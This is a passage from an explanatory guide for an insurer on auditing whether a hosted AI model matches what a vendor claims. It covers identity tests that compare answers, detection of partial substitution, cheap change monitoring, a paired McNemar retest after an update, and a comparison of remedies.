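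Asking a model for its name is a poor test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named only their family and developer, and gave their size or level of compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make a model claim to be another one.

A better test compares many answers. The method of Gao and colleagues needs only black-box access to the service, and works as follows:

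1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each prompt was a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference copy and ten from the service, using the same settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
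4. The program adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the service set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.
5. The program shuffles all the answers into two new sets many times and repeats the calculation each time.
6. The tester reports a difference if very few shuffles give a result as large as the real one.

Suppose two reference answers match on average at 14 of 50 positions, two service answers at 15, and a reference answer and a service answer at 10. The difference is 14 + 15 − 2 × 10 = 9. It should be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. If only four of 1,000 shuffles give 9 or more, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

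The tester has to choose an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, and frequent testing makes false alarms likely. At a rate of 1%, a daily test would raise three or four false alarms a year even if the service never changed. Gao and colleagues used this rate but repeated each test on ten sets of answers, and failed a service only if at least half of the tests found a difference. They also accepted two common levels of precision, so a service had to differ from both to fail.

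With about 250 answers from the service, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated). It nearly always detected a model from another family, but distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The tester can run its own reference copy of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the insurer would normally have to use answers that it or the vendor saved during the acceptance test. The identity test could then show that the service had changed since the acceptance test, but not that it was running the right model at that time.

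The insurer also reaches the model only through the application layer, so a new help page could change the answers and cause a false alarm. The vendor should therefore run the identity test directly on the model, with the insurer watching or receiving the raw answers.

### When only some requests go to another model

A host that wants to save money undetected can send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, Gao's test did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test rarely detected compression even when the compressed version supplied every answer. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

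Newer tests are better at finding partial substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester ranks that answer against others, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more sensitive method. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look out of place. The threshold for raising an alarm comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one set of tests, the method raised an alarm when more than seven of 200 answers were out of place.

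On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows how often the method detected a substitute that wrote 10% of the short answers from a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 98% |
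| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 33% | 62% |

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. In the same short-answer tests, adapted versions of Gao's test and the rank-based test detected none of the main substitutes at this 10% rate. The researchers compared their own method with its rivals, but they applied the same false-alarm rule to every method.

The method still has serious gaps. Mei and colleagues almost never detected the previous release when it ran on its developer's own platform and wrote longer answers. Services with 4-bit compression passed the short-answer tests. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of the time, so the finished assistant would probably also fail if the insurer tested it this way. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used to audit a closed model.

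Whether queries can reveal a substituted model also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates that about 72 queries would reveal a 4-bit version of one small model when the 4-bit version handled 10% of requests, but only with a prompt that allows widely varying answers. With a narrower prompt, the 4-bit version was barely distinguishable from the original.

Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. The host has to offer this hardware, and the buyer has to trust the hardware maker instead of the host. The record would not show whether the model's answers are right.

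### Cheap monitoring for changes

A buyer often needs to know only that something has changed, so that it can retest. Some services report the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, and Chauvin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to detect changes from them. They sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in those probabilities. They estimate that the test would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

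They found 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. When asked for details, two hosts declined to give them and two did not reply. The probabilities can't show whether a shift came from a new model, compression or different hardware, or whether the answers got worse. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through one large marketplace reported probabilities.

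The team's 2026 method needs only a service's answers. It looks for prompts to which two first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, sending each up to five such prompts three times a day, and found lasting changes in eight. One matched Together's announced switch from Mistral 7B to Ministral 14B. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service. The researchers couldn't find suitable prompts for roughly a quarter of the services they tried.

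### Retesting after an update

Suppose the vendor tells the insurer that it will move the assistant to a newer model. The insurer runs the same 400 cases on both versions and gets these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 372 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 13 |

The pass rate falls 2.25 percentage points, from 96% to 93.75%. The exact McNemar test uses only the 15 cases whose result changed, because the other 385 don't show which version is better. Of those 15, 12 got worse and three improved. If the update made no overall difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or about 1.8%. Doubling this to allow for a change in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.035.

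Pairing the cases makes the comparison more sensitive. If the insurer had treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the p-value would have been about 0.15, and it might have dismissed the fall as chance.

The result justifies delaying the update while claims handlers read the 12 new failures and the vendor looks for a cause. An increase of 2.25 percentage points in service would mean 4,500 more failures a year, but so few cases changed that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred to about 8,000. The estimate also assumes that the 400 cases are independent of one another and resemble real conversations.

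The insurer should run both versions at the same time, with the same graders, rather than reuse the results that got the old version accepted. Some of those passes may have been lucky, and the lucky ones would tend to turn into failures on a second run even if the model had not changed.

A higher p-value also doesn't show that an update is safe. With six new failures and three new passes, the p-value would be about 0.51, but one of the six failures might be a false statement that the insurer had approved a claim. That failure alone should stop the update, because the insurer has ruled that even one is unacceptable.

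### Choosing between the remedies

The insurer has four main ways to deal with changes, and each misses something. The grading times below assume three minutes per answer.

| Remedy | Cost to the insurer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Little while the shared service offers it, then possibly the price of a dedicated server | Serving faults, changes to the application layer, and undisclosed compression or substitution |
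| Notice period | Time to negotiate, and staff ready to test at short notice | Changes that the vendor doesn't know about or doesn't report |
| 50 test questions a week | About 130 hours of grading a year | Rare failures, and topics outside the 50 questions |
| Full retest | 30 hours of grading for 600 cases, or 250 hours for 5,000 | Anything that changes before the next retest, and very rare failures |

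A fixed snapshot is the best option because it prevents many changes, but a buyer that never updates misses improvements and repairs. Notice of a change is useful only if the insurer can act on it in time. Three days might be enough for two claims handlers to grade 400 prepared cases, which takes 20 hours, but not 5,000 cases.

Weekly questions mainly catch faults that affect many answers. If a fault spoils 4% of answers, asking 50 questions has an 87% chance of producing at least one bad answer, but the chance falls to 22% if the fault spoils only 0.5%. The insurer should make the questions look like ordinary enquiries and spread them over the week, since a fault may come and go. An LLM judge can screen the answers to save grading time.

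For the claims assistant, a sensible plan would combine a fixed snapshot with the weekly questions and daily monitoring by the vendor. The vendor should also log the model name that the host returns with each answer, which takes almost no effort. An unexplained alarm from the monitoring or the weekly questions would lead to a paired retest of 400 cases. A planned change of model would require the full acceptance test, because the new model may have faults that the old cases don't cover.

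The insurer also needs a plan for a failed retest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to check whether a customer reviews its vendors' model updates and has a fallback or can return to the previous version. If the host has already retired the old model, the insurer will have to rely on its call centre until the vendor fixes the new one.
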